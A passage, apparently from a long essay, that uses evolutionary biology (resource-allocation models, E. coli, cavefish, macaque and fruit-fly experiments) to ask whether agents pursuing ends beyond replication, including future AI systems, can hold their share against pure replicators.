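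One such assumption is that growth and reproduction are separate activities. *Annual Plant Life Histories and the Paradigm of Resource Allocation* (1992) traces the all-or-nothing prediction to this assumption. An agent has no reason to postpone an activity that serves both growth and its other ends. For example, a company has no reason to put off starting an orchestra if the orchestra would bring in enough good recruits to pay for itself.

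### Risk of death or theft

Suppose that the agent runs a constant risk *h* per unit of time of losing everything. Growth is then worth less, because the agent may not survive to use what it builds. The switch moves forward to

t = T − (1/h) ln[r/(r − h)]

Poitrineau and colleagues derive this formula for a colony whose workers die at the rate *h* while its sexuals survive. If *h* is a tenth of *r*, the switch moves only from 1 growth time before the end to 1.05. The agent has only a 41 percent chance of surviving until the switch, and its expected payoff over ten growth times falls from 8,100 to about 3,100. But the same risk cuts the expected payoff of a constant 10 percent diversion from 900 to about 370, so postponing still yields far more. The agent should spend everything from the start only when the risk is about as high as the growth rate.

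Spending early protects nothing if the payoff is as exposed to loss as the holdings. Thieves can take a collection of paintings, for example, but not a concert that the audience has already heard. Poitrineau and colleagues find that the switch from growth to reproduction again comes one growth time before the end when sexuals die as fast as workers. *Phenological evolution in annual plants under light competition* (Silva, Hansson and Johansson, 2024) reports the same result for uncrowded plants that lose leaf and seed tissue at equal rates.

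A risk of death that varies over time can change the pattern of reproduction as well as its timing. In numerical experiments, *The Effect of Time-Varying Mortality and Carbon Assimilation on Models* found that the number of separate reproductive periods could depend on how mortality varied within the season.

These calculations suit an agent that cares only about its average payoff. But a lineage of annual plants multiplies from year to year, so a single year without seed ends it. King and Roughgarden's model of annual plants, restated in *Solving Singular Control Problems in Mathematical Biology, Using PASA* (2020), therefore maximises the expected logarithm of seed yield, which penalises very bad years heavily. When the environment is unpredictable, this favours a long period of growing and reproducing at the same time. According to *Optimal reproductive efforts and the timing of reproduction*,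 such a plan produces less seed on average, but its yield varies less and the risk of extinction is lower. Cohen had also found that when season length is random, the best transition from growth to reproduction is gradual, and it becomes more gradual as the variation increases.

Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects*, doubt that realistic levels of uncertainty favour mixed production. They modelled a bee whose season averages 50 foraging days. When the season's length varied evenly by up to 10 days either way, the best strategy was still to switch all at once, but earlier. Mixed production did better only when the variation was larger, as in their example of 15 days either way. A colony that switches before the earliest possible end of the season will have some offspring however short the season is, so it has less need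 to hedge.

Near Würzburg, Germany, real colonies of this bee raise workers and sexuals together for about 11 days. Season length there has a standard deviation of only about 5 days. Even with a bell-shaped distribution of season lengths, which allows some very short seasons, the model gave a transition of less than 5 days. The first lesson for a mixed agent is to switch from growing to spending sooner if it does not know when its period of growth will end.

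How much an agent should hedge also depends on whether its copies share the same fate. Koshkin, Zalles and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness*, found that plants should mature earlier when their lifetimes are more strongly correlated. If plants die independently, a large population gets close to the average result every year, so each plant can risk maturing later. A mixed agent with many scattered copies could likewise postpone spending for longer than one whose copies would all fail together.

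An agent can also adjust its plan to events. The review *Mathematical modeling for developmental processes* describes a model by Iwasa in which growing conditions alternate unpredictably between good and bad. A small plant early in the season should grow in both. Later it should grow in good conditions but turn to reproduction in bad ones, and near the end of the season it should stop growing whatever the conditions. Similarly, fruit fly larvae that have reached a critical weight keep growing if food is plentiful, but start saving their reserves for the adult body if food runs short.

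### Diminishing returns

The table treats the thousandth concert as being as valuable as the first. If only the total number of concerts matters and nothing is uncertain, dropping this assumption doesn't change the plan, because the most concerts is still the best outcome, however little the last one adds. Koshkin and colleagues make the corresponding point about seeds. When the total is uncertain, an agent with diminishing returns should hedge, while one with increasing returns should gamble on a late switch.

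The plan does change if returns diminish with the *rate* of spending, as they do for someone who would rather hear a concert every week than a thousand in the final week. Organisms face limits of this kind. Johansson, Brännström and colleagues (2018), in *Twelve fundamental life histories evolving through allocation‐dependent fecundity and survival*, mention eggs that compete with their siblings for resources and water fleas whose brood chambers hold a limited number of young. Wenk and Falster describe a study of cacti in which plants that put more into flowering lost a larger fraction of their flowers to insects. Such limits favour growing and reproducing at the same time. Johansson and colleagues found twelve kinds of optimal schedule, including some in which the organism never completely stops growing.

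How gradual the spending should be depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose payoff accrues at a rate equal to the square root of spending. Over ten growth times, the agent should then divert almost nothing at first, about 7 percent three growth times before the end, 23 percent two growth times before the end, and everything during the last growth time. Against a pure replicator that started equal, it finishes with 16 percent of the total, compared with 27 percent for the switcher.

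If payoff accrues as the logarithm of spending, every doubling of expenditure is worth the same, whether the agent spends a little or a lot. The best fraction to divert is then

1 ÷ [r(T − t)]

until the last growth time, when the agent again spends everything. With ten growth times ahead, it should divert 10 percent at the start and 20 percent at the halfway point. It finishes with only 3.5 percent of the total. A longer horizon now costs it share, because it trails the pure replicator by a factor of e × *rT*. Over a hundred growth times that factor is about 270, while an agent that always diverts 10 percent trails by a factor of 22,000. So even an agent that wants some of its other ends straight away can reduce its losses greatly by leaving most of the spending until late.

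Returns to growth can also diminish. Poitrineau and colleagues consider colonies in which each worker gathers less food as the colony grows. In one case, with a season of 200 time units, their equations imply that the colony should grow for about 27 units, until it has nearly 100 workers, and then stay at that size until time 155. During that period it can spend 95 percent of its income on sexuals and 5 percent on replacing dead workers. After that, it should stop replacing workers.

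A mixed agent that had reached its most productive size could spend just as freely, but only while no pure replicator could start a second colony on the same ground.

### Ends that cannot wait

Spending on some ends loses value with delay. A child needs care now, and a species that dies out this century can't be saved in the next. If the value of spending fades at a constant rate, the formula for risk applies with that rate in place of *h*. The agent should still grow first if it grows faster than the value fades, and should otherwise spend at once.

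Spending early reduces an agent's final share no more than spending late, but it achieves less. An agent that diverts everything during the first of ten growth times, and nothing afterwards, finishes with the same 27 percent share as the switcher, with a payoff of 1 instead of 8,100. To justify spending early, an end must be so urgent that each unit of resources spent on it is worth thousands of times more early than late.

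Animals in seasonal environments face a version of the problem. Ejsmond (2015), in *Seasonality in offspring value*, cites marine copepods, tiny crustaceans whose earliest eggs contribute far more to the next generation than later ones. This favours parents that store reserves and later use them to breed, a strategy called capital breeding. An agent that knows when an urgent need will arise can similarly save for it.

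An agent can't grow first and pursue its ends later if those ends govern how it grows. A firm that wants to deal honestly with its customers can't deceive them for thirty years and then make up for it with extra honesty. If honesty slows the firm's growth, it does so in every year of growth, and the firm's share falls as it would if it constantly diverted resources from growth.

### Goals that change during growth

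An agent that postpones spending must have the same goals when it switches from growth as it had at the start. Life-history models usually include this assumption, since an organism's payoff is offspring throughout its life. The closest biological parallel to a change in goals is conflict within a colony. Mitesser and colleagues note that their model treats the colony as a single unit, although some workers of the bee they studied can leave to hibernate and found their own nests. Raising such a worker may be a poor use of the colony's food even if leaving is good for the worker.

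Those workers turn to reproduction too early for the colony's good. An agent that postpones its other ends is at greater risk from parts that never stop growing. After ten growth times of choosing staff, habits or software for their ability to expand, it may find that nobody left in charge wants the concerts it postponed.

By the standard of its original goals, an agent that loses them does as badly as one that dies. So a 10 percent risk of losing them per growth time again leaves a 41 percent chance of reaching the switch with the goals intact. Under competition, losing the goals is worse than dying, because the agent's holdings survive and keep growing under what is now a pure replicator.

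### Rivals and endless horizons

The date of the switch also depends on competitors if size gives an agent power over its neighbours. In a dense stand, a plant that stops growing early ends up shaded by the rest. Silva and colleagues looked for the flowering date at which no single plant would do better by flowering earlier or later. With their standard settings, uncrowded plants should flower two thirds of the way through the season, and crowded plants about five sixths of the way through. Each plant gains by slightly outgrowing its neighbours, but when all of them delay, each produces about 18 percent less seed than if all flowered at the earlier date. A mixed agent could face the same pressure from rivals that use their size to hinder it, and would then have to give up some of its payoff to defend the rest.

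All these schedules are set by counting back from a final date, *T*. Without one, the time to switch to spending, *T* − 1/*r*, never comes. An agent that grows at a constant rate can always get more by waiting longer, but if it always waits, it never spends anything and behaves exactly like a pure replicator, whatever it values. A risk of death lower than the growth rate does not solve this problem, because the expected payoff still rises with every delay. Economists meet a similar problem in the theory of saving when people are patient enough.

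Animals do stop growing, because their growth slows. In the model by Johansson and colleagues, the organism has no fixed final date but may die at any time. Its income rises only with the three-quarter power of its body mass, so doubling its mass raises its income by about 68 percent. In the simplest case, where the risk of death is a constant *h* a year, a unit of growth brings in extra income for an average of 1/*h* years. The animal should stop growing once the yearly extra income per unit falls to *h*, because further growth would then return less than it uses. An agent that can keep copying itself into empty territory, perhaps by settling space, doesn't reach that point until the territory runs out, so it has no reason to start spending before then unless it commits itself to a date in advance.

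## How much do traits that do not aid reproduction cost real organisms?

How fast a mixed agent loses share depends on how much pursuing its other ends slows its growth. Biologists have to measure this effect in living things, and they rarely find a trait that greatly reduces reproduction and has never helped its owner, because selection has usually removed such traits already. Most of what they know comes from traits that became useless after an experimenter changed the surroundings or the animals moved somewhere new, such as a cave.

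### Rich individuals hide the trade-off

A simpler method is to check whether individuals that do more of one thing do less of another, but this often misses trade-offs. In 1986 the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong showed why. Suppose two birds each gather 100 units of food. One puts 60 into eggs and 40 into fighting disease, and the other does the reverse, so the trade-off is plain. If the second bird instead gathers 200 units and splits them in the same proportions, it puts 80 into eggs and 120 into fighting disease, more of both than the first bird. Fighting disease still leaves it less food for eggs, since it would put 120 units into eggs if it split its food as the first bird does, but comparing the two birds would not reveal this.

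The trade-off disappears from view when individuals differ more in what they acquire than in how they divide it. Let *A* be what an individual acquires and *B* the fraction it puts into reproduction, so that it spends *AB* on reproduction and *A*(1 − *B*) on everything else. If *A* and *B* vary independently, the two kinds of spending rise and fall together whenever

variance of A ÷ mean of A² > variance of B ÷ [mean of B × (1 − mean of B)]

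If individuals put half of their resources into reproduction on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the right-hand side is 0.04. The trade-off is then invisible once the standard deviation of income exceeds about a fifth of the average. A comparison of firms or families can mislead in the same way if the prosperous ones both give more away and grow faster.

Burying beetles, which raise their young on the carcass of a small animal, are a recent example. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* (2024) looked for evidence that extra care shortens parents' lives. But parents that cared for their brood longer also tended to live longer afterwards, which the paper attributes at least partly to differences in the parents' resources. Comparing whole species reduces this problem, because averages smooth out differences in resources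 between individuals. But *Understanding immune function as a pace of life trait requires environmental context* concludes that only experiments can show a trade-off beyond doubt. An experimenter can change how much otherwise identical organisms invest in a trait, or change which traits the environment favors and watch the population evolve.

### What RNA sheds when only speed counts

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, came close to making a pure replicator. They wanted to know what would happen to a molecule if the only demand on it were the "Biblical injunction, multiply". They used the RNA genome of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. In nature this RNA encodes the virus's protein coat and part of the enzyme that copies it. In the test tube, Mills and his colleagues supplied the enzyme and the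 raw materials, so the RNA needed only the stretches that the enzyme recognises.

They let the enzyme copy the RNA for 20 minutes, moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and repeated the step 74 times. To keep favouring the fastest copiers, they shortened the copying time in stages to 5 minutes. After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the 74th, it had shrunk to 17 percent of its original length. The enzyme now made RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight, and because each molecule was shorter, new copies appeared 15 times as fast.

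A full-length molecule in the same tube would have grown as slowly as an agent that diverted 93 percent of its growth. The discarded genes explain only part of this difference. Shortening alone accounts for roughly a sixfold gain, and Mills and colleagues suggest that the survivors had also come to work better with the enzyme. The short molecules could win only because the experimenters supplied what the missing genes had provided. Outside the tube, where an RNA must enter a bacterium and have its own enzyme made, they would have left no descendants. The 15-fold gain is therefore an upper extreme, for a replicator that only has to be copied and has all its other needs met by others.

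### The price of a useless protein

A living cell has to keep its own machinery running, so it has much less to discard. Scott, Gunderson and colleagues (2010), in *Interdependence of cell growth and gene expression*, made the bacterium *E. coli* produce large amounts of an enzyme, β-galactosidase, that did nothing for it under the conditions of the experiment. Their theory divides the cell's protein into a part that the cell can't reduce and a part that it can shift between tasks. Useless protein takes room from the second part, which gives

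fractional loss of growth = useless share of protein ÷ (1 − fixed share of protein)

Yan and Lin (2025), who compare this theory with four others, put the fixed share in *E. coli* at about 52 percent. A useless protein that makes up 1 percent of the cell's total protein should then slow growth by about 2.1 percent. In the three growth media that Scott and colleagues used, the measured slowdowns were 2.0, 1.9 and 2.0 percent, with margins of error between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points. The percentage slowdown hardly depended on the medium, although the cells grew almost three times as fast in the richest medium as in the poorest.

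The fixed share acts like upkeep in the share formula. If 1 percent of a bacterium's protein is useless, its numbers would halve relative to a rival without the useless protein about every 50 doublings, rather than every 100 as they would without the fixed share.

Other estimates are broadly similar. Yan and Lin list five more measurements from *E. coli*, in which growth falls by 0.9 to 2.2 percent for each percent of protein, and give about 0.9 percent for one well-studied set of yeast strains. *A Theoretical Lower Bound for Selection on the Expression Levels of Proteins* estimates the loss at one to two times the protein's share of the total. It also predicts that the loss should rise in proportion to the amount of protein unless a single protein exceeds a tenth of the total, which few if any do.

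One result fits less well. *Cost of Unneeded Proteins in E. coli Is Reduced after Several Generations in Exponential Growth* (2010) found that making unneeded protein greatly slowed the growth of cells that had just moved from an overnight culture to fresh food. After several generations of exponential growth, the cells were still making the protein, but it slowed them much less. The paper attributes the difference to the time a cell needs to build up its ribosomes, the machines that assemble proteins. If that is right, measurements taken soon after a change of food overstate how much unneeded protein slows cells that are growing steadily.

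Biologists also disagree about why unneeded proteins slow a cell's growth. In the theory of Scott and colleagues, the finished protein is the burden because it takes up room. The review *Conditionally unutilized proteins and their profound effects on growth and adaptation* (2023) cites work by Stoebel, Dean and Dykhuizen that attributes the burden of lactose-digesting proteins to the process of making them. If a mixed agent built a concert hall, the first explanation would imply slower growth for as long as the hall stood, and the second only during construction. For an average gene in *E. coli*, the five theories that Yan and Lin compare give estimates of the burden that differ by a factor of only about two.

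### When selection removes a costly trait

The lactose system also lets researchers test whether evolution responds to growth losses of this size. Dekel and Alon (2005), in *Optimality and evolutionary tuning of the expression level of a protein*, switched on the lactose genes with a chemical that triggers them but that the bacteria can't digest. Full production of the lactose proteins slowed growth by about 4.5 percent when no lactose was present. When lactose was plentiful, the proteins sped up growth by up to about 17 percent, before subtracting the slowdown from making them. From the curves for these two effects, they calculated how much protein a cell should make at each level of lactose.

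They then let populations evolve for several hundred generations at different lactose levels, with the genes kept switched on. Production rose slightly where lactose was abundant and disappeared where there was none, close to what the calculation predicted. This pace roughly matches the share formula. A mutant that avoids a 4.5 percent reduction in growth doubles relative to the others every 22 generations, so it takes about 440 generations to grow from one cell in a million to half the population.

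*Quantification and Classification of E. coli Proteome Utilization and Unused Protein Costs* reports the same direction of change across the whole cell. Strains that researchers selected for fast growth consistently made less unused protein.

Yet ordinary *E. coli* still makes a great deal of protein with no visible use, even after a very long history of competition. *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* reports that in a simple glucose medium, genes with no detectable benefit account for 31 percent of protein production, or about 22 percent after a correction for genes that back each other up. By the estimates above of how much unneeded protein slows growth, the bacterium would grow between a fifth and two fifths more slowly than a version without these genes. Most of the slowdown comes from genes that matter in other conditions, so a cell that dropped them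 would do well in this medium but badly elsewhere.

Cells keep a surplus of many essential proteins, which may look wasteful. In *Protein overabundance is driven by growth robustness*, Choi, Lo and colleagues (2024) explain that cells do this because running short slows growth far more than having too much. Much of what looks like diversion in a bacterium therefore protects its growth against shortages. A useless protein made at the same level would not last, as Dekel and Alon's populations without lactose show.

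### Eyes in the dark

Animals are harder to manipulate, but some have lost energy-hungry organs on their own. The Mexican tetra is a small fish that has eyes in surface waters but has eyeless populations in caves. In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) estimated the energy needed for its eyes and the part of its brain that handles sight. They put it at 15 percent of resting metabolism for a 1-gram fish and 5 percent for an 8.5-gram fish, because the eyes and brain make up less of a larger fish.

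Such an organ uses energy even when idle. According to measurements used in *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design* (2026), a blowfly's eye consumes a third as much oxygen in darkness as in bright light. The light receptors of vertebrates use more energy in the dark than in the light.

Cavefish may save even more energy by lacking a daily metabolic rhythm than by lacking vision. *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (2014), an earlier paper by the same team, compared swimming fish of both forms. Surface fish raise their metabolism every day, even in constant darkness. Cavefish don't, and this saved them 27 percent in energy when each form was in its natural light conditions.

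These are shares of an energy budget, and they mean fewer offspring only if energy limits breeding. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* (2023) points out that few studies have checked how much food the tetra's caves contain. The naturalist Charles Breder, who observed the fish there at length, doubted that they were short of food. Conditions may have been harsher when the fish first arrived.

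Selection for another trait could also have removed the eyes as a by-product. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* connects eye loss to another sense that helps cavefish in the dark. But Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014), in *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae*, found no sign that smaller eyes help young fish feed. Cavefish fry catch prey in the dark better than surface fry, but among hybrids of the two forms, fry with reduced eyes had no advantage.

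Darwin had a simpler explanation, disuse. In darkness a mutation that damages the eye does no harm, so such mutations accumulate until the eye no longer forms. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* argues for this explanation in a South American cave fish that finds its way by generating an electric field. Generating the field can take up to a quarter of the fish's energy, and the cave fish produce stronger fields than their surface relatives. The paper infers that the cave fish have enough food and that their eyes probably decayed without selection favoring the loss. The inference is shaky, since a fish that uses a lot of energy on a sense it needs could still benefit from losing one it doesn't.

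Newer work has not separated the two explanations. *Brain Transcriptomics Reveals Molecular Mechanisms of Cave Adaptation in Triplophysa Loaches* (2025) found that vision genes were less active and smell genes more active in a blind Chinese loach. It suggests that vision declined partly through harmless mutations, and that the fish also redirects scarce energy to smell. Both are plausible, but either process would leave vision genes less active, so comparing gene activity can't determine how much each contributed.

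### Abilities that decayed without a payoff

Bacteria provide a better test, because researchers can follow many populations from the same start. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of *E. coli*, and glucose has been their only intended food ever since. Each day the laboratory moves one hundredth of every culture to a fresh flask, which allows between six and seven doublings. Their ancestor could also grow on many other substances. If keeping those abilities slowed growth on glucose, selection should have removed them.

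Vaughn Cooper and Lenski once concluded that losing unused abilities had increased the fitness of E. coli populations grown on glucose. After 20,000 generations, the populations' fitness on glucose had risen by about 70 percent, while their performance on other foods seemed to have dropped quickly and in parallel. Such losses during the period of fastest adaptation are what one would expect if losing the abilities increased fitness.

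*Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* (Leiby and Marx, 2014) found that the test behind this conclusion was unreliable. The test used a dye to measure respiration in unshaken plates. It indicated that the bacteria had become worse even on glucose, the one food on which they had certainly improved. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, it registered respiration although the bacteria didn't grow. Leiby and Marx instead measured growth directly in shaken cultures, mostly on the foods where the old test had found the clearest declines.

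At 20,000 generations, growth on foods other than glucose had improved in 165 cases and declined in 99. By 50,000 generations, it had improved in 119 and declined in 167. The reversal came from "mutators", strains with defective DNA repair whose mutation rate can be about a hundred times normal.

| Generations | Strains | Grew faster than ancestor | Grew slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Normal mutation rate | 118 | 58 |
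| 20,000 | Mutators | 47 | 41 |
| 50,000 | Normal mutation rate | 80 | 52 |
| 50,000 | Mutators | 39 | 115 |

If losing an ability helped a strain reproduce, strains with a normal mutation rate should also have lost it over tens of thousands of generations, but they mostly did not. By contrast, five of the seven mutators, the strains with a high mutation rate, had come to grow less well on almost every alternative food. A further test supports random damage as the cause. Many mutations make proteins less stable, and unstable proteins often work better at lower temperatures. At 30°C instead of 37°C, mutators recovered the ability to grow in 35 of the 61 cases where they had lost it completely, compared with 6 of 23 for the other strains.

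There were exceptions. All 12 populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early on, and growth on maltose tended to decline or disappear, which suggests selection. Leiby and Marx also concede that trade-offs needn't produce parallel losses, because each population adapts through different mutations, and a mutation's side effects can depend on the other genes present. Only engineering the mutations one at a time would prove which were beneficial. In an accompanying commentary, *The Origins of Specialization*, Cooper (2014) describes most of the early changes as side effects of selection, which broadened growth in some conditions and narrowed it in others.

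Some of the other abilities were also in use. The bacteria excrete acetate while they eat glucose, and dead cells spill their contents, so a flask of glucose soon holds other food. The strongest and most general improvement at 20,000 generations was on acetate. Some apparently useless abilities may therefore have survived because they helped the bacteria reproduce.

### Removed by selection or lost by neglect

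Dekel and Alon's bacteria lost the lactose proteins within several hundred generations, while Lenski's kept most of their unused abilities for tens of thousands of generations. This is probably mainly because Dekel and Alon kept the lactose genes switched on. *E. coli* normally makes large amounts of the enzymes for using a sugar only when that sugar is present. Genes that stay switched off use few of the cell's resources beyond those needed to copy their DNA, so a cell gains almost nothing by losing them.

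The two kinds of loss also happen at different speeds. Suppose that one copy in a million loses an ability by accident. If the loss speeds growth by 1 percent, lineages without the ability can grow from one in a million to half of the population in about 2,000 generations. If the loss doesn't affect growth, the ability disappears only as fast as accidents happen, and about 5 percent of lineages would have lost it after 50,000 generations. If accidents were a hundred times as common, 99 percent would have lost it by then.

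If an ability lasts, we can therefore estimate the most it could be slowing reproduction. Had an unused ability slowed the growth of Lenski's bacteria by even 0.1 percent, a strain without it would have had time to take over within 20,000 generations. This limit is rough, because a mutant with a tiny advantage often loses to one with a larger advantage before it can spread. But it is far below the several percent by which a cell's growth slows when it actually makes proteins.

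A mixed agent would need different protection against each kind of loss. Exact copying can't preserve an end that slows growth, but it can preserve one that doesn't, and it helps to use the ability often enough to notice failures. An agent that postpones its other ends has particular reason to worry about neglect. Like the unused sugars, those ends slow its growth almost not at all, so the agent can't tell from its growth whether it could still pursue them.

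Competition can speed up this kind of decay even when pursuing the end does not itself reduce reproduction. Leiby and Marx note that lineages with high mutation rates often do better in the short run because they acquire beneficial mutations sooner. By 50,000 generations, several of Lenski's populations had evolved high mutation rates while adapting to glucose, and the extra mutations also damaged their other abilities.

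## Can competition itself favour play, cooperation and other costly traits?

Humans make music, tell jokes and form friendships, even though they are products of a long competition to survive and reproduce. This suggests that some habits that take time and energy also help those who have them to compete. The case for pure replicators assumes instead that nothing makes up for the resources a mixed agent diverts from replication.

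### Play and large brains

Young animals use energy on chasing, climbing and wrestling that could have gone into growth. One theory holds that play takes almost nothing away from growth or upkeep, because animals play only with the energy left over from both. Berghänel, Schülke and Ostner (2015), in *Locomotor play drives motor skill acquisition at the expense of growth*, tested this on wild Assamese macaques in Thailand. The researchers followed 17 infants from birth, recorded when each first performed each of 38 motor skills, measured the animals' size every month from photographs, and tracked how much food was available (Berghänel 2016, *Immature development in wild Assamese macaques (Macaca assamensis)*).

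The researchers found that monkeys that played more grew less, after allowing for food. Differences in play accounted for up to half of the variation in growth between individuals. *Play linked to sluggish growth in infant monkeys* (Lee, 2015) reports that greater skill went with 30 percent slower growth. Earlier studies had found that playful animals grow faster, but they had not controlled for energy intake, and differences in intake can hide a trade-off between play and growth.

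In return, the monkeys that played more learned motor skills sooner. Skilled monkeys might also play more because they are skilled, so the researchers checked which came first and found that play did speed up learning. Males played more than females, learned faster and stayed smaller for their age. When food became more plentiful, males put the extra mainly into play and females put it into growth. Berghänel suggests that this fits their adult roles, and Lee notes that males grew especially slowly while practising skills they would need for fighting. *Prenatal stress effects in a wild, long-lived primate* reports that young macaques kept playing when food was scarcer, though they played less.

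Nobody has shown that the more playful macaques left more offspring. Play probably delayed their maturity, which would be a disadvantage. The best reason to think play benefits them is indirect. A habit that slows growth this much would be unlikely to last if it had no benefit. The demands of play also differ between species. Lee cites estimates that play takes at most 9 percent of a kitten's daily energy, and that a pronghorn fawn that never played would weigh 7 percent more at twelve weeks.

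Biologists have measured both the drawbacks and the benefits of larger brains more directly in guppies. In 2013, a team led by Alexander Kotrschal reported breeding lines of guppies with larger and smaller brains. Large-brained females did better in a numerical learning test, but the large-brained lines had smaller guts and produced fewer young. Large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015), Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues put both kinds of fish into six artificial streams with a natural predator, the pike cichlid. Over five months, large-brained females survived 13.5 percent better than small-brained ones, but brain size made no detectable difference to the survival of males.

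If a female's reproductive output were simply her chance of survival times the size of her broods, this advantage would make up for broods up to 12 percent smaller, but in a stream without predators it wouldn't make up for any reduction. Whether a large brain helps or hinders reproduction therefore depends on the fish's surroundings and can change with them.

### Competition that wastes its own gains

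Competition can also favour costly traits that benefit only the individual that has them, and sometimes shrink the whole population. For example, *Removal of Sexual Conflict Reduces Male Toxicity and Female Resistance in Drosophila* explains that the seminal fluid of male fruit flies contains chemicals that make a female lay more eggs and mate less readily with other males. The chemicals also shorten her life. The male still gains if the extra eggs outnumber those lost through her early death, since another male might have fathered her later eggs. Females evolve resistance, which favours stronger chemicals.

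Holland and Rice (1999), in *Experimental removal of sexual selection reverses intersexual antagonistic coevolution*, removed the conflict by pairing flies at random and allowing each only one mate. A male could then have no more offspring than his partner, so any reduction in her offspring reduced his equally. After 47 generations, males had become less harmful and females less resistant. The monogamous populations also had a higher net reproductive rate than populations in which flies still competed for mates. Holland (2002), in *Sexual selection fails to promote adaptation to a new environment*, puts the difference at about 30 percent. With unlimited growth, a monogamous population would double relative to a competing one about every 2.6 generations.

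Every male in the competing populations was, in effect, replicating as hard as he could, but as a group they replicated more slowly. A community of agents that refrain from harming one another could likewise outgrow a community of pure replicators. But it would have to keep harmful newcomers out, because in a mixed population a harmful male still has more offspring than his gentler rivals.

The result has been hard to generalise. Critics suggested that inbreeding or accidental selection explained it. Rice and Holland (2005), in *Experimentally enforced monogamy*, calculated how large these effects could have been and rejected the criticisms. But Innocenti, Flis and Morrow (2014), in *Female responses to experimental removal of sexual selection components in Drosophila melanogaster*, found the opposite in a similar experiment, with females from monogamous populations laying fewer eggs. Some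 of these populations were then allowed to mate freely again, and 25 generations later they had recovered part of the loss. In a later experiment by Holland, flies adapted to heat for 36 generations, and competition for mates neither sped up nor slowed the adaptation. The flies had little time together, and the males did not evolve to be more or less harmful.

*Meta-analytic evidence that sexual selection improves population fitness* (Cally, Stuart-Fox and Holman, 2019) combined 459 results from 65 evolution experiments and concluded that sexual selection typically benefits a population more than it harms it. The benefits were larger under stressful conditions and smaller for direct measures such as extinction rate. Competition can therefore waste a large part of what a population produces, as it did in the fruit flies, but populations do not usually gain by ending it.

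### Costly display

Biologists explain some extravagant traits as signals that are hard to fake. A peacock in poor health can't grow a splendid tail, so the tail is good evidence of health. People may write songs, tell jokes or give feasts partly for the same reason. This offers some hope for agents that pursue ends beyond replication, since rivals that gave up such displays would lose mates, allies and customers.

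Bostrom considered this possibility and gave three reasons to doubt that it would preserve what people value. First, much display in nature serves to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying don't need. Second, advanced agents may find ways to prove their qualities that use fewer resources. A bank already prefers a borrower's accounts to an expensive watch as evidence of wealth, and an auditor might test a digital mind in simulations or read its code. Third, many such displays are worthless or harmful. Competition for status has produced gang fights and the ceremonial destruction of property as well as music.

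The last point applies to much of sexual selection. *The stagnation paradox* discusses the example of elk antlers. A male with larger antlers can win more fights, but if every male grows larger antlers, the males as a group win no more mates than before. For AI agents, the more serious problem seems to be that there are easier ways to prove ability than through displays such as poetry. A customer who can run a program on a thousand sample tasks has little reason to judge its ability by the poetry it writes.

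### Why plankton stay diverse

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made a broader case for optimism in a talk in December 2025. Alexander had feared that competition among fast-copying AI systems would turn them all into identical maximisers of power and reproduction. Millidge replied that bacteria and plankton already face competition about as harsh as that, in fairly uniform surroundings, yet no single species has replaced the rest. An organism with a fixed energy budget can't be best at everything, so organisms specialise. Putting more energy into any one ability also brings diminishing returns. Each new species creates openings for others that can eat it, infect it or live on its waste.

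Millidge particularly emphasizes frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common. Predators, parasites and competitors adapt to a successful species because it is common, which gives rarer types an advantage. Millidge compares this to politics, where weaker players band together against whoever is about to take over.

A small model shows how much diversion this could allow. Suppose that each type's growth falls by *k* times its own share of the population, with growth measured as a fraction of the pure replicator's maximum rate. A mixed agent that diverts a fraction *c* of its growth then settles at

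mixed agents' share = ½ × (1 − c/k)

If *c* is 10 percent and *k* is 20 percent, mixed agents keep a quarter of the population indefinitely. If *k* is instead 10 percent or less, they disappear.

The protection works only if whatever holds back the common type does not hold back the other type as much. A virus that has adapted to a widespread enzyme will infect every cell that has the enzyme, whatever else the cell does with its resources. Plankton are diverse in how they feed, defend themselves and reproduce, but this is little evidence about whether any of them could pursue an end beyond reproduction and still compete. As with separate niches, a pure replicator could take up each way of life and devote no resources to anything else. Still, Millidge's example is good evidence against the fear that competition must make everything the same. Carlsmith makes the related point that there may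 be no single ranking of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

### Cooperation and the origin of values

Plankton presumably have no values, so Millidge turns to humans, arguing that their values evolved under strong competition, largely because cooperation is a powerful way to compete. People who work together can defeat people who fight alone. Affection and friendship help people find and keep partners, while anger and envy lead them to punish those who take more than their share. Play and curiosity make them explore. Many other mammals have versions of these drives, which suggests that they are not unique to humans.

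Societies then turned the drives into teachable ideas such as duty, justice and charity. Millidge sees liberalism as a similar invention because it lets people who disagree about a lot trade and work together. Liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and competing AI systems might arrive at comparable arrangements for the same reasons. Carlsmith is less sure that this record means much, because liberalism's century or so of success came against few of the possible political strategies. Some untried ones may be both more competitive and much worse to live under.

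Game theory gives the standard account of when cooperation pays. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. An agent that cheats a cooperator earns 5, and its victim earns nothing. If they meet only once, each does better by cheating. Now suppose that after every round there is a chance *w* of another, and that an agent cheated once never cooperates again. Cheating brings 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, whereas cooperation brings 3 every time. Cooperation pays at least as well if

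3 ÷ (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w ÷ (1 − w)

which is true whenever *w* is at least one half. Two agents that will probably meet again can therefore cooperate even if neither cares about the other.

### Would AI agents meet the conditions?

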